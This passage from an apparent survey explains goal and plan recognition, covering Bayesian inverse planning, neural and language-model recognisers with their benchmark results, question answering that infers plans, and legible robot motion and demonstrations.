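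The method gives a likelihood of zero to any goal that the person never achieved, which is a serious limitation. If someone moves a mug towards a coaster, hesitates and puts it down elsewhere, the program can't infer that they were aiming for the coaster. The bounded planner in the previous section can infer a goal from a failed attempt, but Zandonati and colleagues gave up this ability to save computing time.

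A language model can also score the goals it proposes, without a planner to test them. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* for a robot that helps someone cook. The person might say "I want something sweet and healthy" and start fetching ingredients. As the person acts, the language model adds and drops possible dishes and scores how well each fits. The robot uses planning only to choose what to do next.

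In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps when it didn't know the possible recipes and couldn't ask questions. Four other methods averaged between 11.4 and 13.4. When Ghose and colleagues gave the robot a list of all 30 recipes, its average fell to 1.9, so even with a good proposer, it took about three more unnecessary steps per meal without the list. The test was fairly easy for the proposer, because the dishes were familiar ones such as oatmeal and smoothies, and the simulated cooks never made mistakes or changed their minds. *IntentVLM* (2026) addresses open-ended recognition from video.

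### Goals that nobody proposes

None of these methods can infer a goal that its proposer never generates. Zandonati and colleagues, for example, assign weights only to the programs in the current pool.

Even with many more samples, an observer can miss the true goal. Suppose each proposal has a one in 1,000 chance of being the true goal, and the observer makes two proposals after each of 12 actions. The chance of never proposing the true goal is 0.999²⁴, or about 98 percent. With 50 proposals per action, it is still 55 percent. It may be better to track the overall probability of each action and search more widely when it suddenly drops. This would trigger a wider search in the vinegar example but not in the instant noodles example.

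An unlimited set of goals also needs a prior. The observer can't give infinitely many goals the same probability, because the total would be either zero or infinite. A common solution is to give goals with longer descriptions lower priors, but a goal that is short to describe isn't always common. Word frequency isn't a reliable guide either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues found that it matched people's guesses poorly unless they flattened it, and the match was best when a word 10,000 times as common as another was only about ten times as probable. Zandonati and colleagues rely mainly on a language model to favour plausible goals, and they note that they can't update this prior with new data.

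Finally, the observer has to decide how much detail a goal should include. With equal priors for tea, the hot-water bottle and the plant, tea starts at 33 percent. If the observer replaces tea with black, green and herbal tea, and again gives every entry the same prior, the three teas together start at 60 percent, although the observer has learned nothing new about the woman. A language model that phrases one goal in several ways can cause the same error. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm merges identical words, but it is harder to recognise that two differently worded goals are the same.

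Mixing levels of detail among the candidate goals causes a problem. A person can have the goals "make a hot drink" and "make green tea" at the same time, so the two shouldn't compete for the same probability. The observer can either keep all the candidates at one level or record which goals are kinds of others, as Kautz did in his plan library.

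## Using neural networks and language models to recognise goals

Besides proposing goals, neural networks can take over other parts of goal recognition, including the planning. Some researchers train a network to predict a goal directly from actions. Others describe the situation to a general-purpose language model and ask it which goal is most likely. Still others use Bayes' rule, but have a language model write the description of the world or estimate the probability of each action.

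| Design | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|
| Trained network | Tens of thousands of solved examples from the same domain |
| Language model asked directly | A description of the situation and the candidate goals |
| Language model writes the world model | The rules in ordinary language, and a program for planning and inference |
| Language model estimates likelihoods | A record of the actions in words, and sometimes training examples |

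### Training a network on solved examples

Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task*, built a program called GRNet. Its network reads the names of the observed actions in order and assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every fact that could be part of a goal. A version of Blocks World with up to 22 blocks has 506 such facts, including "C is on B". The program adds up the numbers for the facts in each candidate goal and picks the goal with the highest total.

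In Chiari and colleagues' illustration, an actor picks up block C, stacks it on B and then picks up F. One candidate goal is to have F on C and C on B, and the other is to have G on H and H on F. The network gives "C is on B" a score of 1.000 and "F is on C" a score of 0.017, which add up to 1.017 for the first goal. The second goal's total is 0.003.

These totals aren't probabilities, and adding up the scores can favour goals with many facts. If one goal has two facts that score 0.9 each and another has five that score 0.4 each, the second has the higher total, 2.0 to 1.8. But the network scores facts instead of whole goals, so a user can change the list of candidate goals without retraining the network.

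The researchers trained one network for each of six domains, with 55,000 examples per domain. To make the examples, they had a planner solve random problems and kept between 30 and 70 percent of the actions in each plan. The table covers three of the domains, and each cell gives the percentage of problems solved by landmark counting, then by GRNet.

| Share of actions observed | 30% | 50% | 70% |
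|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World | 38.9, 53.4 | 52.9, 69.4 | 76.0, 82.6 |
| Satellite | 69.0, 71.9 | 83.2, 84.0 | 90.3, 93.7 |
| ZenoTravel (air travel) | 47.9, 77.0 | 68.8, 89.7 | 87.1, 96.0 |

GRNet did better than landmark counting in all six domains, and took an average of 0.06 seconds per problem compared with 1.16. Half of the test plans came from a planner not used in training, and the results were similar for both planners. The network had therefore learned more than the patterns in one planner's plans, though nobody tested it on people.

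But GRNet needs a lot of training data. When it was trained on 11,000 examples from the Satellite domain, a fifth of the full set, its accuracy was below 40 percent even when given 70 percent of the actions. Landmark counting needs no training examples. GRNet also can't handle an action or fact that was missing from its training data, so a new appliance in the kitchen would require more training.

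Researchers call such methods *model-free* because the recogniser doesn't use a description of what actions do. But Chiari and colleagues' planner needed such a description to produce the training examples. Without one, researchers have to collect records of real behaviour in which the goals are known.

*A Survey on Model-Free Goal Recognition* (Amado, Shainkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes two alternatives. One uses reinforcement learning. A program learns by trial and error in a simulator how valuable each action is for each goal, and the recogniser then picks the goal whose values best match the observed actions. This is close to inverse planning, except that the values are learned rather than computed by planning, but each new goal requires more training in the simulator.

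The other option is to learn an approximate description of the domain from data and then use an ordinary recogniser. The data must cover a wide variety of state changes, and some methods that learn from images need a picture of every possible change. Mistakes in the learned description also harm recognition. Amado, Pereira and Meneguzzi (2023) write in *Robust Neurosymbolic Goal and Plan Recognition* that Ramírez and Geffner's methods tend to return a very large number of goals in learned domains. Amado and colleagues' system adds a network that predicts which states probably came between the observed ones, and they report precision up to 60 percent higher in these domains.

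### Asking a language model directly

A language model has been trained on a lot of text about kitchens, deliveries and stacking blocks, so it may not need any examples of goal recognition. Language models have also become much better at planning. *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compared three of them with an established planner, and *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models* cites the results as evidence that the best models nearly match such planners on well-known domains. Recognising a goal might seem easier than planning, because the model only has to judge someone else's plan.

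The zero-shot study tested this in May 2026. "Zero-shot" means the models received no solved examples. Each prompt contained the formal description of the domain, the starting state, the candidate goals and the observed actions. The problems came from four domains. Blocks World had about 20 candidate goals per problem, Campus had two, and Driverlog (truck deliveries) and Dock-Worker Robots had about seven each. The table shows how often the true goal was among those the recogniser ranked first.

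| Share of actions observed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 44.8% | 59.4% | 69.0% | 87.4% | 98.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67.3% | 68.5% | 76.7% | 85.5% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.3% | 37.1% | 45.5% | 55.0% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 44.3% | 31.9% | 36.4% | 37.5% | 44.8% |
| Qwen 3.5-9B | 3.0% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 21.2% | 24.5% |

GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model that anyone can download, did far better than GPT-5.4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Qwen's low scores are weak evidence of how well it can infer goals, because it often returned nothing.

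The first column overstates how well the language models did, because it counts ties as correct, as in Ramírez and Geffner's tests. A model that gives every goal the same score would therefore have an accuracy of 100 percent. In Campus, with 10 percent of the actions visible, GPT-4o had an accuracy of 100 percent, but it returned both candidate goals in 14 of the 15 problems.

*Precision* corrects for this much as Abdelwahed and colleagues' positive predictive value does. A model that returns four goals, one of them right, scores 25 percent on that problem.

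| | Goals returned at 10% | Precision at 10% | Goals returned at 100% | Precision at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark counting | 1.3 | 39% | 1.2 | 89% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 28% | 1.3 | 94% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 15% | 1.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 16% | 1.8 | 32% |

By this measure, landmark counting was clearly ahead of GPT-OSS when there was little evidence, and slightly behind it when the whole plan was visible. GPT-4o must have made some use of the extra actions it saw, though much less than the others did, because it was right about as often with 1.8 guesses as with 4.1. This counts against the study's conclusion, based on GPT-4o's flat accuracy, that the model fails to take in new evidence.

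The order of the answer may also have hurt some models' results. The prompt asked for the scores first, then the top goals, then an explanation. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so an explanation written after the scores can't improve them. The researchers chose this order to keep the explanation from swaying the scores, and they leave open whether the reverse order would help.

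Some models can work through a problem before answering, and the gap between GPT-OSS and GPT-5.4 may reflect how much each model did this as well as how capable it is. GPT-OSS generated about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem. GPT-5.4 generated about 1,200, not much more than GPT-4o's 900, so it probably did little work before giving its scores.

The explanations contained plain errors. In one problem, GPT-4o wrote that none of the candidate goals mentioned block D, although several did. GPT-5.4 was once given a complete plan and still worked out the wrong final stack of ten blocks. The prompt also didn't mention that some actions might be missing. In one case, GPT-OSS found that the listed actions couldn't directly follow one another, concluded that it couldn't infer anything and gave every goal the same score. Mentioning the missing actions in the prompt might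 have prevented this, whereas landmark counting is designed to allow for them.

More capable models have appeared since May 2026, so these scores don't measure what language models can do now. The study also used familiar domains with their usual names. Language models plan much worse when researchers replace such names with meaningless ones, and nobody has yet checked whether GPT-OSS would score as well at recognising goals after the same change.

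### Having a language model write the world model

A language model can avoid judging the goals itself by translating the situation into a form that an inverse planner can use. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2023), in *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)*, did this for short written stories about a game show, in which a contestant tries to reach one of three trophies. NIPE works as follows:

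1. GPT-3.5 translates each sentence into code, after seeing two or three examples of such translations. The program rejects any code that doesn't run.
2. The program draws up a map that fits the description.
3. A planner finds the lowest cost of reaching each trophy from each square the contestant passes.
4. The softmax rule and Bayes' rule turn these costs into a probability for each trophy. Trophies that cost less to reach have higher priors.

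In one story, the gold trophy is two steps east of Alice, the silver is three steps south and the bronze five. Alice walks four steps south. People concluded that she wanted the bronze trophy. NIPE gave the same answer, but GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured the silver.

We set β = 1 and give each step, and picking up the trophy, a cost of 1. We ignore the possibility that Alice picks up a trophy she doesn't want. The total costs for gold, silver and bronze are 3, 4 and 6, which give priors of 44, 33 and 22 percent. After three steps south, gold is almost impossible and silver leads bronze by 60 percent to 40, because the steps fit both equally well and silver had the higher prior. Alice is now at the silver trophy. The probability that she continues south is 0.09 if she wants silver and 0.71 if she wants bronze. After the fourth step, bronze leads by 84 percent to 16.

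Across 18 stories, NIPE's answers correlated at 0.93 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.66 for GPT-4 and 0.10 for GPT-3.5, the model NIPE used for translation. The language models did worst when the rules were unusual. In some stories, for example, a key opens only doors of a different colour. On these, GPT-4's answers had almost no correlation with people's, and GPT-3.5's had a negative correlation, as if it had matched keys to doors of the same colour.

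Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, extended the approach to pictures, and to beliefs and preferences as well as goals. In their system, LIRAS, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash reads the instructions and writes a model of the world, including what each action does, and a model of the actor, including the possible goals and what the actor can see. Gemini then converts each picture into a list of facts, one grid square at a time. A Bayesian program based on SIPS, the particle filter for bounded planners, uses the models and facts to infer the actor's goals, beliefs and preferences.

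The table shows correlations with people's average judgments. In the last column, Gemini wrote the same models but then answered the questions itself, without the Bayesian program. OpenAI's o3 reasons at length before it answers.

| Task | LIRAS | o3 | Gemini with its own written models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks: beliefs | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Food trucks: desires | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
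| Astronaut: value of packages | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Astronaut: effort of each terrain | 0.75 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| Gems: each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Gems: each door needs two keys | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Gems: keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Gems: keys open doors of another colour | 0.74 | 0.79 | −0.11 |
| Gems: two players | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.53 |

The last column is good evidence that Gemini's main weakness was in drawing the inference, since it had the same written models as LIRAS. It doesn't show that every language model needs a separate program to draw inferences, because o3 came close to LIRAS or beat it in five of the nine rows, and the researchers didn't try giving o3 the written models.

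The mazes with reusable keys show what the planner adds. In one maze, the player walks towards a distant blue key. If each key works only once, this suggests the player wants gem B, because a player who wanted any other gem would have fetched the nearer keys. If keys are reusable, the distant key also opens both doors on the way to gem A, so A and B become about equally likely. People and LIRAS changed their answers when the rule changed, while the other models mostly still chose B.

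LIRAS also comes close to a model that experts built by hand. Baker and colleagues' food-truck model scored 0.78 for beliefs and 0.91 for desires on nearly the same scenarios, so the model Gemini wrote did no worse on beliefs but a fair amount worse on desires. However, LIRAS works only on grids, and someone has to state every rule, even that people can't walk through buildings.

### Having a language model supply the likelihoods

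Many situations are too complicated to write down as a planning problem. In these cases, a language model can replace the planner. It estimates how probable each observed action would be under each hypothesis about the actor's goal and beliefs, and a program combines these estimates using Bayes' rule.

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues used this method in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025). They tested it on MMToM-QA, a set of 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people looking for things in an apartment. Half the questions are about goals and half about beliefs. The videos show about 36 actions on average. The program first turns each video and its written description into a list of facts and actions.

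Large language models contain more knowledge about the world, but small ones take less computation to train for a particular task. The researchers therefore trained a small model on 1,000 similar videos and used it to correct a large one. They multiply the large model's probability for each action by the trained small model's probability, then divide by the small model's probability before training. Suppose the large model gives "open the cabinet" a probability of 0.3 and "open the fridge" 0.7, and training has changed the small model's probabilities from 0.4 to 0.8 for the cabinet and from 0.6 to 0.2 for the fridge. The results are 0.6 for the cabinet and 0.23 for the fridge, so after rescaling the cabinet has a probability of 72 percent.

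With a language model of 405 billion parameters, the combined system answered 81.3 percent of the questions correctly. The best earlier system, which also used Bayesian inference, scored 76.7 percent, GPT-4V scored 44.0 percent when asked directly, and people scored 93.0 percent. Training a smaller model of 8 billion parameters for the task raised the score from 65 to 76 percent, while replacing it with the larger model, without training, raised the score only to 69 percent. The combined system also scored about 80 percent in each of several new story settings, such as ancient Egypt and outer space.

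*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used no training examples and also automated the choice of what to infer. Some questions can be answered from what a person saw, while others depend on their goal or on what happened earlier. AutoToM starts with the fewest hidden variables that might answer the question and considers only the latest action. A language model generates a few possible values for each variable and estimates the probabilities that link them. If the answer is still too uncertain, AutoToM adds another variable or includes one earlier step.

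To decide whether an addition is worthwhile, the program calculates

utility = −(entropy of the answer) − 0.02 × (number of hidden variables)

where entropy measures uncertainty. It is 0 for a certain answer and 0.69 for an even choice between two. In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. Does she believe they are fresh? AutoToM's first model includes only what she saw and what she believes, and gives a probability of 50 percent. Its utility is −0.69 − 0.04 = −0.73, which is too low. The program then brings in her goal and her action, because someone who wants a beautiful bouquet wouldn't use roses she knew were damaged. If that raised the probability to 97 percent, the utility would be about −0.2, and the program would stop.

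On five sets of questions, AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for GPT-4o, the model that supplied its estimates. When the researchers chose the variables by hand, the average was 82.7 percent, so automating that choice lowered it by only 1.8 points. The gain over GPT-4o was largest on MMToM-QA, where the score rose from 44.0 to 75.5 percent, and smallest on short everyday stories, where it rose from 82.4 to 86.9 percent. Papernotes' *AutoToM*, a summary of the later conference version, gives an average of 82.4 percent for AutoToM and 73.9 percent for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. That lead is about half of AutoToM's lead over GPT-4o.

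AutoToM's utility formula gives confident inferences a higher score, whether or not they are right. When a woman has only filled a kettle, an observer should be unsure whether she wants tea or a hot-water bottle. AutoToM would keep adding to its model as if that uncertainty meant the model was incomplete. The tests can't reveal this problem if every question has one correct answer.

### Whether to keep the planner

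The main argument for an explicit planner is that each action changes the probabilities of the possible goals in a predictable way. If Alice walks past the silver trophy, the probability that it is her goal has to fall. GPT-4o had no such constraint, and its inferences improved little with ten times as many actions.

Bayes' rule provides this benefit only if the likelihoods are sound. Suppose a language model overestimates the probability of each action under one goal, relative to another, by 20 percent. The error hardly matters after one action, but after 36, the length of a typical MMToM-QA video, it has multiplied the odds by about 700. A planner's errors can build up in the same way if its assumptions about the actor are wrong, but someone can find and change those assumptions.

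How easily a person can check a hybrid depends on what the language model contributes. A person can read the rules that Gemini wrote for LIRAS, notice that they treat a reusable key as disposable, and correct that line. In AutoToM, a person can see which beliefs and goals the program considered and what probabilities it used, but not why the language model chose those probabilities. In GRNet, a person can see only the scores for each fact.

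Learned models have the advantage when nobody can write down the rules. With a language model, nobody has to specify that people can't walk through buildings, or that vinegar in a kettle probably means someone is descaling it. This advantage matters less where a reliable description of the domain already exists. In the zero-shot study, landmark counting took less than five seconds per problem and gave more precise answers than any of the language models until the whole plan was visible.

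The hybrids' lead in accuracy may not last. GPT-4 was far behind NIPE in 2023, but by 2025 o3's judgments matched people's about as well as LIRAS's did in four of the five gem games. Better language models should also improve the hybrids by making fewer mistakes when translating rules and estimating likelihoods. Researchers would have to test each new model both alone and in a hybrid, as Ying, Truong and colleagues did with Gemini, to find out how much the Bayesian part still adds.

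## Reading actions that are meant to be understood

The recognisers described so far treat the actor as if nobody were watching her, but people often act with an observer in mind. If a woman on the phone catches her husband's eye and holds up an empty mug, she is asking for tea. He would misread her if he thought she was just tidying up.

Cohen, Perrault and Allen (1982), in *Beyond question answering*, distinguished *keyhole recognition* from *intended recognition*. In keyhole recognition, the actor is unaware of the observer or acts without regard to him, as if the observer were watching through a keyhole. In intended recognition, the actor acts or speaks so that the observer will recognise her goal. Cohen and his colleagues were designing question-answering programs, and users expect such programs to respond to unstated goals. Later researchers added *adversarial recognition*, in which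 the actor tries to hide her goal or mislead the observer.

The same action can be different evidence in each case. Suppose the husband thinks his wife is equally likely to want to make tea or to pour boiling water down a blocked drain. If she wants tea, she starts with the kettle half the time and a mug the other half. If she wants to clear the drain, she always starts with the kettle. If she fills the kettle while ignoring him, the probability that she wants tea is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or 33 percent.

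Now suppose she wants him to know what she is doing. She knows that an ordinary observer would give tea a probability of 33 percent after seeing the kettle and 100 percent after seeing a mug. If she chooses between the two in proportion to those figures, she will start with the kettle only 25 percent of the time when she wants tea. His posterior for tea after seeing the kettle is then 0.25 / (0.25 + 1), or 20 percent. The kettle is now stronger evidence against tea because, if she had wanted tea and wanted him to know it, she would probably have picked up a mug.

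If she wants to hide that she is making tea, she will always start with the kettle. An observer who knows this should leave the probability of tea at 50 percent.

### Answering the plan behind a question

Questions are the most familiar case of intended recognition. In 1980, James Allen and Raymond Perrault described a program that plays the clerk at a railway station's information desk. A traveller asks when the Montreal train leaves, and the clerk answers "3:15 at gate 7", although the traveller didn't ask about the gate.

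The program reasons from both her question and the goals people usually have at a station, which are to board a train or to meet one. Her question suggests that she wants to know the departure time, and that she needs it for something she plans to do. Someone meeting a train would ask when it arrives, so she probably wants to board. The program then looks for obstacles to that plan. She has to be at the right gate at the right time, and nothing suggests that she knows the gate, so the clerk tells her the gate as well as the time.

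The same reasoning works for incomplete questions. If a traveller says only "The 3:15 train to Windsor?", he hasn't said what he wants to know. The clerk tells him the gate, because the traveller wants to board that train and already knows when it leaves.

Plan recognition also handles questions that people don't mean literally. "Do you know when the train leaves?" is usually a request for the time, and a clerk who just says "yes" has misunderstood it. But a parent leaving a child at the station might ask the same question to check that the child knows, and want only a yes. To tell which is meant, the listener has to work out which plan the question belongs to.

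A listener can also go beyond what the speaker meant. In another of Allen and Perrault's examples, a customer asks a shop assistant where the steaks are, and the assistant replies, "How many do you want?" The assistant has inferred that the customer wants steaks and decided to get them himself. He might do this even if he knew the customer had planned to fetch them. Recognising what a speaker wants the listener to understand is therefore a narrower task than inferring everything the speaker is trying to do.

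### Predictable and legible movement

A robot that works beside people needs them to be able to infer its goals from its movements. Anca Dragan, Kenton Lee and Siddhartha Srinivasa showed in 2013 that two desirable properties of a robot's motion, predictability and legibility, can conflict. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

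Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, assume that observers expect efficient movement. If a path has cost C, its predictability score is exp(−C), so the cheapest path is the most predictable. To measure legibility, they first calculate what an observer would infer partway along the path:

P(g | path so far) ∝ P(g) × exp(V(start, g) − V(here, g))

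where V is the lowest cost of reaching goal g from a given point. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels out, as it does in Masters and Sardina's shortcut for routes. The legibility score is the average probability of the true goal over the whole path, with more weight on the earlier parts.

Suppose a robot's hand is at the front of a table. One cup is 50 cm straight ahead. The other is 30 cm to the right and 40 cm ahead, so it is also 50 cm away. Every 10 cm of movement costs 1, and the cups have equal priors. The robot wants the right-hand cup. It can go straight there at a cost of 5, or swing out by moving 30 cm to the right and then 40 cm forwards, at a cost of 7. (A real arm would smooth the corner into a curve.)

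After moving 10 cm to the right, the hand is 44.7 cm from the right-hand cup and 51.0 cm from the other. The odds on the right-hand cup are exp(5.10 − 4.47), or about 1.9 to 1, a probability of 65 percent. The table compares the two paths.

| Distance moved | 10 cm | 20 cm | 30 cm | 40 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight path | 56% | 65% | 76% | 88% |
| Path that swings right | 65% | 78% | 86% | 88% |

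With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for these four points, the legibility score is 0.66 for the straight path and 0.75 for the longer one. However, the longer path's predictability score is only about one seventh of the straight path's.

Dragan and Srinivasa's program finds a legible path by starting with the most predictable one and repeatedly adjusting it to raise the legibility score. The program has no explicit rule for exaggeration, but its paths bend away from the other object much as an animator would draw them.

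### How much exaggeration helps

The formula sets no limit on this exaggeration. If the hand in the example continues to the right until it is 60 cm from where it started, the probability of the right-hand cup rises to 94 percent, although the hand is 50 cm from that cup and no closer than it was at the start. A person would wonder whether the robot was reaching for either cup. The formula can't represent that doubt because it includes only two goals. Dragan and Srinivasa proved that in some two-goal cases their program would keep making the path less predictable without end. They therefore put an upper limit on the path's cost and called the permitted range a *trust region*.

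They tested these ideas on people recruited online. The first experiment had 432 participants and used videos in which a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human reached for one of two objects. Some participants drew the path they expected, then rated how well the actual path matched it. The predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on a seven-point scale, a small effect. The difference was clear for the dot but absent for HERB. The researchers also report a difference for the human, but the printed p-value is 0.28, which would not normally count as significant.

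When the researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move, each imagined a different path. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another thought the robot would push against that object for support. A single cost function can't describe what all these people expect.

Other participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored zero, and a correct answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. This effect was also small, and it was weakest for the human character, where people who saw the legible path answered accurately but waited longer. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people have strong expectations of human movement and lose confidence when a person departs from them even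 slightly.

The second experiment tested the limit on exaggeration with seven paths for the dot and collected 297 responses. Scores rose as the researchers relaxed the limit from its minimum to 40, then stopped rising. The researchers had expected scores to fall at the highest limit, 320, but found no significant fall. Most people who saw the path for that limit either answered almost immediately or waited until the dot arrived.

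To find out what people thought partway through the movement, the researchers showed the first half of three paths to another 90 people. Confidence and accuracy were highest for the path with a limit of 40. People who saw the path with a limit of 320 were more likely to believe that the dot was heading for neither object. So some exaggeration helps people infer the goal, but too much makes them doubt that the goal is either of the objects.

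The layout also limits what exaggeration can do. If the robot wants the middle one of three objects, bending the path either way suggests one of the others, so the straight path is already the clearest. The observer's position matters too, because someone sitting at the right-hand end of the table might hardly notice the hand swinging towards them. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* that earlier methods assumed an observer who could see everything, and they add the observer's viewpoint to the calculation.

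*Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extends the same mathematics to robot deception and to gestures such as pointing.

### Legible plans from an ordinary planner

A program can improve an arm's path by changing its shape slightly, but a sequence of separate actions can't be adjusted in this gradual way. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* instead has an existing planner produce up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal. After each action in a plan, the program uses a cost-based recogniser to calculate how certain an observer would be of the true goal from the actions so far. It averages these results for each plan, subtracts a penalty for the plan's length and picks the plan with the highest score.

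The observer may not know everything the robot knows. In the paper's example, a scout robot searches a building full of toxic gas while a commander follows its position on a map. The robot can detect obstacles that don't appear on the commander's map. If it took the easiest way round them, the commander might think it was heading for a different room. The robot therefore uses its own map to calculate how much effort each plan takes, but uses its estimate of the commander's map to judge how clear the plan is. It chooses a route that crosses some obstacles and takes more effort, but stays away from the other rooms.

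This requires two levels of reasoning about minds. The commander has beliefs about the robot's goal, and the robot has beliefs about those beliefs. If the robot is wrong about what the commander knows, a plan it considers clear may confuse the commander.

Persiani and Hellström tested their method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems per domain and four candidate goals per problem. The table gives results for four domains when the observer sees every action. Each figure gives legibility as a multiple of the most efficient plan's, so 1.43 means 43 percent more legible.

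| Domain | Legibility, no length penalty | Plan cost | Legibility, small penalty | Plan cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks World | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Intrusion | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Without a length penalty, the program's Blocks World plans were more than six times as long as necessary, because some loops of actions make the goal clearer each time the robot repeats them. The penalty limits this, just as the trust region limits how far the arm swings. In Intrusion, the program found no plan that made the goal clearer than the shortest plan did.

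Hiding actions from the observer also affected the domains differently. When the observer missed 80 percent of the details, the gain in Logistics without a penalty fell from 3.08 to 1.15, while the gain in Intrusion rose from 1.00 to 1.16. Persiani and Hellström conclude that it is hard to predict how much the method will help in a new domain. They scored the plans with the same kind of recogniser that had chosen them and did not test them on people, so these gains don't show that a person would find the plans clearer.

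### Showing and doing

People also change their behaviour when they want someone to learn from it. Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Showing versus Doing*, model this with the rule from the kettle example, in which a demonstrator favours actions that lead an ordinary observer to the right answer:

P(path | goal, showing) ∝ P(goal | path)^α

The probability on the right is what an observer would infer from the path if the actor were only doing the task. The number α sets how strongly the demonstrator prefers clear paths, and the kettle example used α = 1. A teacher picking examples of even numbers faces a similar choice. Three even numbers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, are just as likely to be 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but the first set suggests that the lesson is about the number 2.

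In their first experiment, people moved through a grid towards one of three goals. Half only did the task. The others knew that a partner would watch their path, and they earned a bonus based on how well the partner then did. When the goal was in the upper right corner and another goal was in the lower right, going up first was clearer than going right first, although both routes were equally long. For the two goals with such a choice, people with a partner took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the others. People with a partner also swerved more often on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

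The second experiment was about what to avoid as well as where to go. Orange, purple and cyan tiles were each either safe or carried a two-point penalty, and only the demonstrator knew which. People doing the task took efficient routes, while people showing it visited a greater variety of safe colours. Those showing it also returned to already visited squares an average of 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 for those doing it. People earned about the same number of points in total either way.

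An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program, which treated every path as that of someone just doing the task, learned the tile values better from people who were showing than from people who were just doing the task. But Ho and colleagues had ruled out one likely mistake by not allowing the program to give any coloured tile a positive value. Without that restriction, an observer who saw someone step back and forth between orange and purple might conclude that she enjoyed it, when she only meant to show that both colours were safe.

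Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, tested how much less human observers learn when they treat a demonstration as ordinary action. They collected 464 paths from people who were either doing a similar task or demonstrating it. Other people watched a path and judged which colours were safe. Only some of these observers were told that the demonstrator was trying to communicate.

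Watching someone who was deliberately demonstrating multiplied an observer's odds of judging correctly by about 1.5, and knowing that the demonstrator meant to communicate multiplied them by about 1.14. For an observer who is otherwise right 70 percent of the time, the first effect raises accuracy to about 78 percent and the second to about 73 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from the demonstrator's choice of path. Knowing the intention may matter more in tasks where an action makes little sense except as a message, such as holding up an empty mug.

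*Communication in Action* also studies demonstrations of how things work. In one task, green tiles sometimes let the player jump over dangerous red ones. A demonstrator might attempt a jump that could fail and lose her points, because an observer who understands what she is trying to do can learn from a failed attempt. In the model that best predicted people's choices, demonstrators rely on observers to make this inference.

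### Two ways to misread the actor

An observer can mistake ordinary behaviour for a message. If the wife is ignoring her husband when she fills the kettle, he should put the probability of tea at 33 percent. If he assumes that she is trying to tell him something, he lowers it to 20 percent because she didn't pick up a mug, which would have been a clearer sign of tea, even though she had no reason to be clear. Similarly, he might take an empty milk carton on the counter as a request to buy milk when she had only forgotten to throw it away.

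He can also miss a message she meant to send. If she chose the kettle so that he would understand, and he treats her choice as an ordinary action, he gives tea a probability of 33 percent instead of 20. He makes the same mistake if he answers "yes" when she asks whether he knows what time it is, or thinks she is tidying up when she raises the mug.

Ho and colleagues' experiment gives some indirect evidence about the first error. Some observers believed that the demonstrator was communicating when she was only doing the task. The researchers found no significant sign that this belief helped them less than it helped observers of real demonstrations, but it made observers more confident whichever kind of path they saw. Even the paths that weren't meant to communicate contained useful information, so the experiment doesn't show how often people see messages in behaviour that has none.

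An observer who isn't sure whether an actor is trying to be understood can treat that as another unknown. If the husband thinks it equally likely that his wife is ignoring him and that she is trying to be understood, the probability that she starts with the kettle when she wants tea is the average of 0.5 and 0.25, or 0.375. The posterior for tea is then 27 percent. Her choice is also evidence about her intention. If she takes a mug instead, the probability that she is trying to be understood rises from 50 to 60 percent, because people who want to be understood choose the mug more often. A glance in his direction would raise it further.

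### Changing the surroundings instead

In an environment where each goal requires different actions from the start, an observer can identify the actor's goal without knowing whether the actor means to communicate. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014), in *Goal Recognition Design*, ask how to change an environment so that anyone acting in it reveals their goal as early as possible. They try to minimize *worst-case distinctiveness*, the largest number of steps an actor can take along an optimal path before the observer can tell which goal it leads to.

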